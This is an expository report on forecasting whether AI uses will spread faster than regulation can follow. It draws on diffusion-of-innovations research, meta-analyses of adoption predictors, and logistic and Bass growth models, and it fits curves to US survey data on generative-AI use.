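# Forecasting which AI applications will spread faster than oversight can follow

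## Spread, oversight and entrenchment, and how a forecast links them

People sometimes adopt a new use of artificial intelligence before lawmakers, regulators or professional bodies have written any rule about it. AI coding assistants, which write and edit software on request, became widespread among developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), without any binding rule written specifically for them. The European Union's AI Act, which *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) describes as the first far-reaching AI law in a major jurisdiction, was proposed in 2021 and enacted in 2024, and it is not specifically about coding assistants.

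Forecasting such cases takes some knowledge of how innovations spread and of how governments and professions make rules. In this report, adoption is the decision by a person or organisation to start using an innovation, and diffusion is the process by which adoption spreads through a population over time. The sociologist Everett Rogers, in his standard textbook *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), reserved "adoption" for a decision to make full use of an innovation. The weaker sense used here is more practical because it is roughly what people mean when they tell a survey that they use AI. However, counting adopters in this sense does not distinguish between users by depth of use, which is how much of a user's work or time involves the innovation. In Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's classic 1943 study of hybrid seed corn in Iowa, the average farmer took three or four years to get from a first small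 plot to planting all his corn land with the new seed, and he would count as an adopter throughout.

Oversight means laws, regulators, professional standards and the policies of institutions, such as an employer's list of approved software. It does not include the technical monitoring of AI models. A use is entrenched when removing or redesigning it has become very expensive or disruptive for those who depend on it.

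### What makes an innovation spread

Mobile phones and video recorders became common in the United States within a few years, while seat belts took decades. Rogers attributed much of the difference to how potential users perceive five attributes of an innovation.

Relative advantage is how much better an innovation seems than what it replaces. In interviews with critical-infrastructure staff, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) found people using AI tools that their employers had not yet approved, largely because of pressure to get more done. One interviewee expected to get rid of "people's subscriptions" once the organisation brought in Microsoft's Copilot. Those subscriptions are decent evidence that the tools seemed better to their users than working without them, which matters more for the speed of adoption than whether they really were better.

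Compatibility is how well an innovation fits users' existing tools, habits, needs and values. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports that the professionals interviewed named poor integration with their existing workflow as a significant barrier, especially in high-stress jobs where any extra effort can be too much. Complexity is how hard an innovation seems to understand and use, and it hinders adoption. For example, physicians may need training before they can use a hospital diagnostic system, while a chatbot takes requests in ordinary language.

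Trialability is how easily people can try an innovation on a small scale before committing to it. Every farmer in the Iowa study first planted hybrid seed on part of his land. Trying a free chatbot takes even less commitment, since anyone can ask it a single question. Observability is how visible the results are to others. An AI-made picture in a group chat shows everyone in the group what the tool can do, whereas an AI-drafted email looks like any other email. In Rogers' scheme, low observability slows diffusion because neighbours and colleagues have less to see and talk about. The scheme leaves out the effect on oversight, which is that an employer or regulator may not notice the use either.

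Rogers gave most weight to relative advantage and compatibility, but researchers have had to measure how well each of the five attributes predicts adoption. He also warned against expecting good ideas to spread on their merits. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795.

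None of the five attributes concerns harm to third parties. A use that suits its users very well but harms other people can score high on all five, so predicting that it will spread fast is not enough to predict whether it will cause trouble.

### Who decides

Rogers also sorted innovations by who decides to adopt them. In an optional decision, each person chooses independently, as when a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay. In a collective decision, the group chooses by consensus, as when the partners of a medical practice agree on a note-taking program. In an authority decision, a few people with power or expertise choose for everyone, as when a company installs an AI assistant on every employee's computer. Authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption if the authorities are keen, and optional decisions usually move faster than collective ones.

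Individuals had already chosen to use AI at work while their organisations' decisions to adopt it were still waiting on budgets. Staff quoted in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* described five-year planning cycles, four-year regulatory cycles and a reluctance to pay for the approved version of a tool.

Rogers also described contingent decisions, which people can make only after someone else has made an earlier decision. Approval steps work this way, since a regulator, employer or insurer must say yes before the user can start. A hospital cannot easily install an unapproved diagnostic system without anyone noticing, but an office worker with a browser and a personal account can bypass an employer's approval in a minute. A forecaster therefore has to ask both whether an approval step exists and whether users can bypass it.

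### The S-shaped curve

The share of a population that has adopted an innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few people adopt at first. Then each period brings more new adopters than the last, until few non-adopters remain and the curve flattens at a final share called the saturation level. Of 259 farmers in Iowa, 10 percent had adopted hybrid corn after five years, by 1933. The share reached 40 percent by 1936, and by 1941 all but two of the farmers had adopted it.

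Rogers estimated that the steep part of the curve tends to begin between 10 and 20 percent adoption, when there are enough users to persuade the people around them. Iowa farmers mostly heard of hybrid corn seed from salesmen, but their neighbours convinced them. Rogers thought the corn reached this threshold in 1935 and that nobody could have halted its spread after that. This is his judgement, as the study did not include any attempt to halt it. An AI use that followed the same curve would go from 10 to 40 percent adoption in the time the AI Act took to get from proposal to enactment.

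The S-curve describes innovations that succeeded. Rogers opened his book with a two-year campaign to get housewives in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, which won over only eleven of two hundred families. At 5 percent adoption, an innovation about to stall can look much like one about to take off, so forecasters who fit growth curves to early data may not be able to tell which they have.

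### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave the best-known explanation of why it is hard to regulate a technology before its use takes off. Avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing what they are and being able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

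His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but no one could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later these effects were obvious, but changing the car meant changing much else, because technologies come to depend on one another. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses a further difficulty, the groups that form around a technology, gain an interest in keeping it, and then obstruct control.

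Collingridge thought that early prediction was hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objected that following this advice also requires prediction. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor car exhaust. Croy thought that people can predict the consequences of many technologies, perhaps most, to some degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

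If Croy is wrong about this, there is little point in forecasting AI uses. He seems to be right at least about the narrower question of adoption. Estimating how many nurses will use a chatbot in two years is easier than estimating how it will change nursing. The easier estimate is also less useful, because a regulator can learn from a sound adoption forecast roughly how much time is left, but not what the rule should contain.

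Legal scholars have a related idea, the "pacing problem", in which law and ethics fall behind technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) treats it as a widening gap. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues there that technologies are developing faster while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. In one of his examples, which involves no new technology, the US Congress tied its deadlines for cleaner air to a particular ozone standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard, so a routine update would make the deadlines absurd.

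Most of Marchant's evidence about technology measures capability or inventors' output: computing power, DNA sequencing speed and nanotechnology patents. Only the growth of internet connections comes close to measuring adoption. Capability can grow quickly while use grows slowly, so these trends do not by themselves show that uses spread faster than rules develop.

Regulators also sometimes wait on purpose, as Srivathsan Karanai Margan points out in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries. They want to avoid stifling a young industry and to see whether the technology survives long enough to need a rule. He reserves the term "pacing problem" for a lag that is "inordinate and unreasonable". Margan also describes companies that exploit the wait by growing quickly in a legal grey area until they are too big to ban, then getting their customers to lobby for them. This strategy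 is nicknamed "Travis's law" after Travis Kalanick, the former head of the ride-hailing company Uber.

### A checkable question

A forecaster can ask whether use X will pass adoption level A in population P before a specific rule takes effect, because anyone can look up the answer afterwards. A specific rule is a binding requirement written for that use, as opposed to general law that already covers it. If the use passes level A first, the oversight lag is the time from then until the rule takes effect. Asking whether the lag is "inordinate and unreasonable" doesn't work as a forecasting question, because two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether the lag was reasonable.

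X has to be a use and not a product, since people use one chatbot for dozens of purposes. Rogers calls this re-invention, meaning the changes users make to an innovation as they adopt it, and he found that innovations that permit it spread faster. The seat belt shows how much the choice of X matters. On Rogers' account, a federal law of 1966 required belts in new American cars. Wearing them stayed optional, except that for about a year from 1974 new cars would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Congress dropped that requirement after a public outcry. State laws on wearing belts followed in the late 1980s, some twenty years after the law on fitting them.

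The question needs to name a survey or other count for level A and population P, and a jurisdiction for the rule. For example, a forecaster could ask whether more than half of practising lawyers in California will use generative AI for client work every week before a binding rule written for that use takes effect there.

A yes would not settle whether general law already applied, whether anyone enforces the rule, or whether the use has become entrenched, so a forecaster should record each of these separately. If the answer for the Californian lawyers is yes, general law will still have applied all along, because lawyers answer for their work whoever or whatever drafted it. A lawyer interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* mentioned the state bar's guidance on generative AI, but that guidance would count as a specific rule only if it were binding. A binding rule, such as a duty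 to disclose AI drafting, might go unenforced for years because judges had no practical way of checking. The use might also be almost universal without being entrenched. A lawyer who can still draft a contract unaided would lose some hours by giving up the tool, but a firm that had let its junior staff go and rebuilt its fees around AI drafting would find it much harder to stop, even if it were the only such firm in the state.

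### Three expectations

Writing on AI and oversight tends to rely on one of three expectations: that rules usually lag behind AI uses, that risky uses spread slowly on their own, or that general law already covers most uses. These expectations are in tension. For example, if general law already covers a use, a late rule specific to that use may not matter much.

Rules can be expected to trail new AI applications, partly because a regulator can hardly write a detailed rule for something nobody has invented. People in the affected professions also report this lag. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, a medical interviewee said that AI "all moves at a pace that the FDA does not", meaning the US Food and Drug Administration, and a legal interviewee described regulation as still "catching up" with practice. But if rules trail nearly every time, a forecaster who always predicts a lag will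 nearly always be right without helping anyone identify which uses to worry about.

A more interesting claim is that risky uses spread slowly even without oversight. The same interviewees were more hopeful about AI in low-stakes work, and some were put off by uncertainty over who is liable for a machine's mistake. One said that adopting AI tools is often "at your own peril". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more generally that AI spreads slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor. He distinguishes between inventing a capability, building products, early adoption and users' later adaptation, and he sees a big gap even between models and products. Medicine seems to offer the clearest support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it takes three to five years for diagnostic AI to go from matching human accuracy in research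 settings to widespread deployment. But that figure includes regulatory approval as well as clinical integration and physician training, so some of the delay comes from oversight and doesn't show that risky uses need none.

Some industries had demanding rules before AI arrived. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) lists aviation, medicine, defence, and oil and gas alongside nuclear power, each with its own regulatory approach that now shapes how it governs AI. Even where existing rules cover AI, a regulator may lack a method for applying them. Nuclear operators support their licence applications with safety cases, which are structured analyses of a plant's design and of which components matter for safety. The paper found few attempts to extend safety cases to AI, and the two it cites for heavily regulated industries deal with hypothetical systems.

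## Studies of which innovation attributes predict adoption

Rogers' five attributes are useful to a forecaster only if they predict adoption reasonably well. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of studies. Typically, they ask a few hundred people to rate a single innovation on each attribute and to say whether they have adopted it or mean to, then calculate how strongly the ratings correlate with adoption or intention. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies, usually giving more weight to larger samples.

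### How strongly each attribute is related to adoption

Tornatzky and Klein (1982), in *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation*, reviewed 75 articles and concluded that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent relationship with adoption. Later researchers have often cited this conclusion, but the statistics behind it were weak. For each attribute, Tornatzky and Klein counted the positive and negative correlations and calculated how probable such a lopsided count would be if both signs were equally likely.

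Few of the articles that Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014) reviewed in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems* reported usable correlations. All five for relative advantage were positive, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. The 13 correlations for compatibility had a chance probability just under the usual 5 percent cut-off. For complexity, six of seven were negative, which narrowly missed that cut-off. Trialability and observability had too few results to test, so their absence from the top three is little evidence that they matter less.

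Counting signs also doesn't measure the size of an effect. To estimate effect sizes, Weigel and colleagues started with 964 works that cited Tornatzky and Klein and ended up with 58 articles, mostly on information technology such as internet banking, email and telemedicine. On average, adoption correlated most strongly with compatibility (.43) and relative advantage (.42), followed by observability (.38) and trialability (.32). Complexity had a weaker, negative correlation (−.28).

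The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one variable that the other accounts for. The square of .42 is about .18, so ratings of relative advantage alone account for about 18 percent of the variance in people's readiness to adopt. If both variables follow a normal distribution, about 64 percent of the people who rate the advantage above the median will also be above the median in readiness to adopt, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A forecaster who relied on these ratings would do better than chance but would still be wrong about more than a third of those people.

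The correlations vary widely around these averages. Weigel and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations for relative advantage lie between .15 and .69. Relative advantage accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in adoption at the bottom of this range and almost half at the top. For complexity, the range runs from −.60 to .04, so in some settings complexity probably doesn't matter.

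*Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations* (Vagnani and Volpe, 2017) is a larger meta-analysis, covering 165 studies of organisations published between 1995 and 2015. Trialability was the weakest predictor, accounting for barely 1 percent of the variance. Vagnani and Volpe also quote the correlations for consumers from *Generalizations on consumer innovation adoption* (Arts, Frambach and Bijmolt, 2011), which are much lower than the other two sets.

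| Attribute | Information technology (58 articles) | Organisations (165 studies) | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | .42 | .39 | .19 |
| Compatibility | .43 | .36 | .21 |
| Complexity | −.28 | −.33 | −.01 |
| Trialability | .32 | .11 | .03 |
| Observability | .38 | .30 | .05 |

Relative advantage and compatibility rank highest in all three columns, which is decent support for the weight Rogers gave them. In the consumer column, however, even relative advantage accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance. This is discouraging for anyone forecasting AI uses, because many of them start with individuals choosing for themselves.

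The percentages for the separate attributes can't be added up, because people who see a big advantage in an innovation also tend to find it compatible with what they already do. In Vagnani and Volpe's data, these two ratings correlate at .47. An ordinary multiple regression on all of their average correlations explains about 23 percent of the variance with the five attributes together, against 15 percent with relative advantage alone. The other four attributes therefore add about 8 percentage points, less than one might expect from the table.

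### What people intend and what they do

Some of these studies measured actual adoption and others measured the intention to adopt. Weigel and colleagues combined the two into a single outcome. This is a problem because consumers' intentions are often poor predictors of what they adopt, as Arts and colleagues note.

The meta-analysis by Arts and colleagues separated intention to adopt from actual adoption. Consumers expressed stronger intentions to adopt innovations that were more complex, matched their needs better and involved less uncertainty. They actually adopted innovations that were simpler and had a larger relative advantage. Arts and colleagues started from construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant choices in abstract terms and immediate ones in practical terms. For example, a camera with forty functions is attractive to someone who might buy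 one next year, but in the shop the same person starts to think about how hard it would be to learn to use.

Organisations seem to behave differently. Chauhan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Intention to use and Adoption of IT Innovations in Organizations*, pooled 30 papers and also separated intention from adoption. Complexity had a correlation of −.32 with intention and .02 with adoption, so organisations were less inclined to want a complex system but about as likely to adopt one. Chauhan, Gupta and colleagues suggest that organisations will put up with complexity if the benefits are large enough. But the intention figure comes from seven studies and the adoption figure from 18, and these may have covered different technologies in different countries, which alone could produce a gap.

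The results of the two meta-analyses agree on relative advantage, which correlates more strongly with adoption than with the intention to adopt. In Chauhan and colleagues' data, its correlation is .46 with adoption and .31 with intention.

The wording of the question also matters. Vagnani and Volpe found that managers' attitudes to an innovation had a correlation of .71 with their answers in studies that asked what they intended, but only .45 in studies that asked what they expected to happen. Managers asked what they expect presumably also consider their budget and their boss. This doesn't prove that expectations are more accurate, because hardly any of these studies included a later check on what the organisation had done.

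Surveys of intention are therefore risky evidence about AI uses, and the error probably varies by use. If consumers' intentions favour complexity, a survey will overestimate adoption of an elaborate AI agent that runs someone's finances and underestimate adoption of a button that drafts a reply to an email. For organisations the error may go the other way, with managers expressing reluctance in a survey about a complex system that they later buy. Feurer (2021) recommends that companies launching very new products design their concept tests around the difference between consumers' mindsets when they state an intention and when they adopt. A forecaster using somebody else's survey can't do this, and is better off with a count of people who already use the application, even if the count is small.

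### Comparing people and comparing innovations

A bigger problem is that most of this research covers one innovation at a time, while a forecaster with a list of AI uses needs to know which will spread faster. Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014), in *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes*, examined 226 publications from 1996 to 2011 and found that more than 85 percent looked at a single innovation. A study of internet banking alone can show which customers adopt it, but not whether it will spread faster than telemedicine.

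An attribute's correlation with adoption can be much weaker across people than across innovations. If everyone rates a chatbot as equally easy to use, the ratings can't predict who will adopt it, and a study would report a correlation near zero. Yet ease of use might be the main reason the chatbot spreads faster than a program that takes a week of training. Something like this may have happened with online government services. *Innovation Adoption Attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams, 2014), a companion review covering cost, image and other attributes, cites a study in which ease of use had no significant effect on adoption. The study's author attributed this to the internet having become part of everyday life.

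The opposite error is to treat a strong correlation between ratings and use within each product as evidence that higher-rated products spread further. People who think highly of a product are more likely to use it, and this is about as true of a product with a thousand users as of one with a hundred million. The correlation can therefore be strong within each product even if a product's average rating is unrelated to how far it spreads.

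Earlier research came closer to the forecaster's question because it more often covered many innovations in one study. In Tornatzky and Klein's review, most studies of social approval covered ten or more innovations. In the companion review of later work, every study of social approval and 93 percent of the studies of cost covered just one. Tornatzky and Klein had recommended studying several innovations at once so that the results would generalise, but researchers mostly studied one at a time.

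Rogers' best-known figure, which comes from the older kind of research, is that the five attributes explain between 49 and 87 percent of the variance in innovations' rates of adoption. This isn't directly comparable with the 23 percent, because it concerns why some innovations spread faster than others, while the 23 percent concerns why some organisations adopt and others don't. Rogers' figure rests largely on early studies that compared how farmers rated a list of farm practices with how quickly each practice had spread. Averaging many farmers' ratings removes most of the differences between individuals, which raises the percentage.

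Figures this high are also suspect because a regression with many attributes and few innovations fits well even when the attributes are irrelevant. With ten attributes and thirty innovations, random ratings would be expected to "explain" about a third of the variance, so a figure of 49 percent from a study of that size would be much less impressive than it sounds. Measuring how well the attributes forecast would require fitting the regression on some innovations and testing it on others. The range may well be right for practices that had already spread, but it does not measure forecasting accuracy, and it gives no reason to expect that the attributes will explain half the variance in how fast next year's AI uses spread.

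### Ratings made too late

Another weakness is that 78 percent of the studies of relative advantage that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed asked people about the attributes after they had decided whether to adopt. Someone who has used a program every day for a year has learned what it is good for, and may also want to justify having chosen it. Either way, adoption produces the high rating, so ratings would correlate with adoption even if ratings made beforehand did not predict it.

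Tornatzky and Klein had warned about this in 1982 and asked for studies that measured attributes before the adoption decision, but such studies remained rare. One study followed users of an office system for three years, starting when the system was installed. Kapoor and colleagues class it as predictive but concede that it was not predictive in the truest sense.

Asking about everything in one questionnaire creates a similar problem. People who are in a good mood, or who tend to tick the right-hand box, will give high answers to every question, which can make unrelated things appear correlated. Vagnani and Volpe tested how much this matters for managers' attitudes. The average correlation between attitude and adoption was .61 in studies that measured both in the same format and .46 in studies that used different formats, so the shared variance fell from 37 to 21 percent. They didn't run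 this comparison for the five attributes, so the size of any inflation in the table above is unknown. Some inflation is likely, because only 45 percent of the studies used different formats and few had any objective measure of adoption.

Vagnani and Volpe also looked for studies that had tested their results on held-out data, and found almost none. This is the most important check for forecasting, because a model can closely fit the firms it was built on and still predict poorly for other firms, let alone for the next technology. Several decades of research have produced good evidence that the attributes are associated with adoption, but very little about how often forecasts based on them would have been correct.

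### Innovations that failed

Rogers criticised his field for a "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation. One result is that researchers mostly study innovations that succeeded. They also do this because a failed innovation may leave no adopters to interview.

The bias is especially harmful to forecasts. If a hundred innovations score high on all five attributes and only twenty spread, researchers who study those twenty will find high scores every time and may conclude that the attributes predict adoption well. But a forecaster who predicts success for every high scorer will be wrong four times out of five. Researchers could discover this only by studying the eighty failures, which they tend to leave out.

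New Coke is probably the best-documented product that did well in tests before launch and then failed. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced the recipe of its main drink. The company says that nearly 200,000 people had taken part in taste tests and that the new recipe had won. The other attributes looked favourable too, since a can was cheap to try, drinking it took no skill, and anyone could watch other people do it. Customers protested in large numbers, and after 79 days the company brought the old recipe back.

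The five attributes can't predict adoption if a forecaster may change the scores after seeing the result, because the forecaster can then make them fit any outcome. For example, it is easy in hindsight to give New Coke a low score on compatibility because people were attached to the old drink. The taste tests measured only flavour, which is one part of relative advantage, and left out how people would feel about losing the drink they already had. A test of an AI application could easily have the same gap. It might show that nurses prefer AI-written notes to their own, but not how they would feel about no longer being allowed to write them.

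New Coke is a single case, so we can't use it to estimate how often innovations that score high on Rogers' five attributes fail. It is also an imperfect test of his scheme because nobody rated it on all five before its launch. A proper test would need a list of innovations that people had rated in advance, including those that failed to spread.

### Whether an attribute has the same effect everywhere

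All of these averages assume that an attribute's effect is fairly stable across organisations. The organisational researchers George Downs and Lawrence Mohr challenged this assumption in 1976. In Vagnani and Volpe's summary of the objection, an innovation's attributes depend on the characteristics of the organisation considering it, so the same attribute is unlikely to have the same effect across many kinds of organisation. For example, a licence fee that a large hospital would barely notice could rule a product out for a village clinic, so the fee's average effect across the two would be a poor guide to how it affects either.

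Meta-analysts can reply that the direction of the effects is stable. All 32 correlations for relative advantage that Weigel and colleagues collected were positive, although they came from technologies as different as tax software and mobile phones. If the effect depended on the organisation as much as Downs and Mohr feared, one would expect some of them to be negative. Vagnani and Volpe did find exceptions. In one study, managers who saw greater benefits were less likely to adopt, and in three others, innovations that seemed easier to try had fewer adopters.

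The evidence on the size of the effects, though, supports Downs and Mohr. Some of the variation between studies comes from chance differences in who was sampled. By a common rule of thumb, researchers can treat the results as estimates of a single effect if chance accounts for at least 75 percent of the variation. For relative advantage in Vagnani and Volpe's data, it accounts for about 16 percent, so most of the variation must come from real differences between the organisations, technologies or study methods.

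Researchers have had only modest success in identifying which differences matter. Chauhan and colleagues report that compatibility correlates with adoption at .40 in developing countries and .29 in developed ones, and that relative advantage matters somewhat more for IT products than for IT services. Vagnani and Volpe expected managers' attitudes to matter more in small organisations, where one person can decide, but found no significant difference by size.

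A forecaster can have some confidence in the direction of the effects this research finds, but should treat their sizes as rough. It also makes sense to collect ratings from the population whose adoption is being forecast. A lawyer practising alone and a partner in a firm of a thousand may be looking at the same AI drafting tool, but the firm has document systems that the tool must work with, a security department, and clients who forbid its use. Averaging the two lawyers' ratings would hide how much better the tool suits the one practising alone.

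## Growth-curve models and how well they forecast

Ratings of attributes can suggest which AI uses will spread, but a regulator also needs to know roughly when. A forecaster can estimate this with a growth-curve model, by fitting an equation to the adoption counts so far and extending the curve.

### The logistic curve and hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed in different American states and districts. He used the logistic curve:

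F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

F(t) is the share using the innovation at time t, K is the saturation level, r is the growth rate, m is the date when the share reaches half of K, and e is about 2.718. The curve follows from assuming that each year's growth is proportional both to the share that has already adopted and to the fraction of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, as if people adopted by copying existing users.

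The equation can be rearranged as ln(F / (K − F)) = r(t − m), where ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is a straight line in time, so once a forecaster assumes a value for K, two observations determine the whole curve.

The Iowa farmers' adoption of hybrid corn can be used to test the model. With 10 percent adoption in 1933, 40 percent in 1936 and K at 100 percent, the logarithms are −2.20 and −0.41, so r is 0.60 a year and the curve reaches 93 percent in 1941. That would have left 18 of the 259 farmers without hybrid corn, and the real number was two. This is a good five-year forecast from two data points, although it was made knowing that hybrid corn succeeded.

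Griliches summarised each area by three numbers: when hybrid corn started there, how fast it spread (r), and where it levelled off (K). He attributed much of the difference in speed to profit. Farmers switched faster where hybrid seed added more bushels per acre and where they had more acres of corn to plant. His later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), also attributes the geographic differences to profitability. Profitability is close to Rogers' relative advantage, except that Griliches measured it from yields and acreage instead of asking farmers to rate it.

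The economic historian Richard Sutch disputed the role of profit. He used the same acreage data to argue that the drought of 1936 persuaded many farmers to adopt hybrids, which survived it better, at a time when the seed did not clearly pay in ordinary years. Griliches also set the saturation levels too low in parts of the South. He put them well below 100 percent, and farmers there had exceeded them by the time Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, re-estimated the speeds of adoption with more recent data.

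Griliches later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with a curve that depended only on time. The logistic equation has no term for improvements in the seed or a collapse in the price of corn. This is a serious limitation for AI products, which developers may improve several times between surveys.

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, Mansfield (1961) applied a similar model to twelve innovations in four industries, among them diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. The time it took for half the large firms to follow the first adopter ranged from under a year to 15 years and averaged about eight. Firms copied one another faster when the innovation was more profitable and more slowly when it cost a larger share of their assets. If this pattern holds for AI, a tool that a firm can rent by the month should spread faster than an equally profitable one that requires new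 machinery.

Mansfield's equation for how fast innovations spread matched the data almost perfectly, but it had six fitted coefficients for only twelve innovations. He also calculated each innovation's profitability after firms had used it, while a forecaster would have to estimate it beforehand.

### The Bass model

If nobody has adopted yet, the logistic equation predicts that nobody ever will. The marketing scholar Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, solved this by letting some people adopt without copying anyone:

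new adopters in a year = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so it always ends at 1, even if half the population never adopts. Multiplying F by the saturation level K gives the share of the whole population that has adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is a non-adopter's chance of adopting this year regardless of what others do, for example after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance rises as others adopt. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with a growth rate of q.

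Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, averaged 213 published sets of estimates and got 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. The first six years with these values are as follows, with each year's new adopters calculated from the share at the start of that year.

| Year | Share at start | Chance of adopting (p + qF) | New adopters | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
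| 1 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| 6 | 27.3% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 37.0% |

In year 2, for instance, the chance that a remaining adopter adopts is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414. Since 97 percent of eventual adopters have not yet adopted, 4.0 percent do so that year. New adoption peaks in year 8 at about 11 percent and then declines.

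The result depends heavily on p. Many published estimates of p are 0.01 or lower. With p at 0.01 and the same q, 14 percent have adopted after six years instead of 37 percent. A forecaster who takes p from the average of past products could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three before having any data to correct it.

The "coefficient of imitation", q, can also reflect things other than imitation. A falling price or a better product will make later non-adopters more likely to adopt than earlier ones were, which raises the fitted value of q even if nobody is copying anybody. This may not matter much for forecasting a date, but it does matter if a regulator wants to slow a use by restricting word of mouth or advertising.

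### A curve through the US series for generative AI

The longest regular series on generative AI use measures how many Americans aged 18 to 64 say they use it at work, outside work or both. The first eight figures below come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and the last comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports the same survey.

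| Survey | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 46.3% |
| First quarter 2025 | 48.0% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 51.9% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 54.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 55.9% |
| First quarter 2026 | 57.9% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% |

Suppose that a forecaster in the early summer of 2026 had drawn a logistic curve through the August 2024 and May 2026 figures, assuming that everyone would eventually use generative AI (K = 100 percent):

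- August 2024: ln(44.6 / 55.4) = −0.217
- May 2026: ln(61.8 / 38.2) = 0.481
- The rise is 0.698 over 1.75 years, so r = 0.399 a year.
- At 80 percent, the logarithm is ln(80 / 20) = 1.386, which is 0.905 above the May 2026 value.
- 0.905 / 0.399 = 2.27 years, so the curve passes 80 percent around August 2028.

As a check, putting August 2028 back into the curve gives 79.9 percent.

If saturation is 75 percent instead, the two logarithms are ln(44.6 / 30.4) = 0.383 and ln(61.8 / 13.2) = 1.544, and r is 0.663. This curve rises faster relative to its ceiling, reaches 70 percent around January 2028 and never reaches 80 percent.

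The August 2026 survey found 60.8 percent, below the 64.1 percent implied by the curve with full saturation and the 63.5 percent implied by the curve with 75 percent saturation. Redrawing the full-saturation curve from August 2024 to August 2026 to include this one extra survey delays the 80 percent date by eleven months, to about July 2029. The apparent fall from 61.8 to 60.8 is probably noise, since two-point differences between surveys of roughly 4,500 respondents can easily arise by chance.

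Using every survey is better than picking two. A straight line through the logarithms of all nine figures, assuming use eventually reaches 100 percent, gives January 2029. But a curve with a 75 percent ceiling fits equally well, and both curves pass within two points of every survey. They will still be only about three points apart in August 2027 and about seven in August 2028. For at least another year or so, anyone forecasting whether generative AI use will pass 80 percent therefore has to get the saturation level from another source.

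The share of people who have ever tried generative AI is one source of evidence about the ceiling on current use. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, an announcement from a technology industry association, puts that share at 75 percent of adults, up from 45 percent two years earlier. Current use would level off at 75 percent if nobody else ever tried generative AI and everyone who has tried it kept using it. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, because people are still trying it for the first time and some who tried it have presumably stopped.

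The curve also badly overestimates early use when extended backwards. The original two-point curve implies that 29 percent of working-age Americans were already using generative AI in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, if adoption eventually reaches 100 percent, or 24 percent if it levels off at 75 percent. Real use must have been far lower, so adoption rose much more steeply before the survey began than any logistic curve through these figures implies, and has slowed since.

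Revisions to the data can also shift the forecast date. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) originally gave the August 2024 figure as 39.4 percent, but the survey's published series now lists it as 44.6 percent. Combining the old figure with the May 2026 one would give a date of February 2028, six months earlier than the current figure would give.

### What goes wrong with early forecasts

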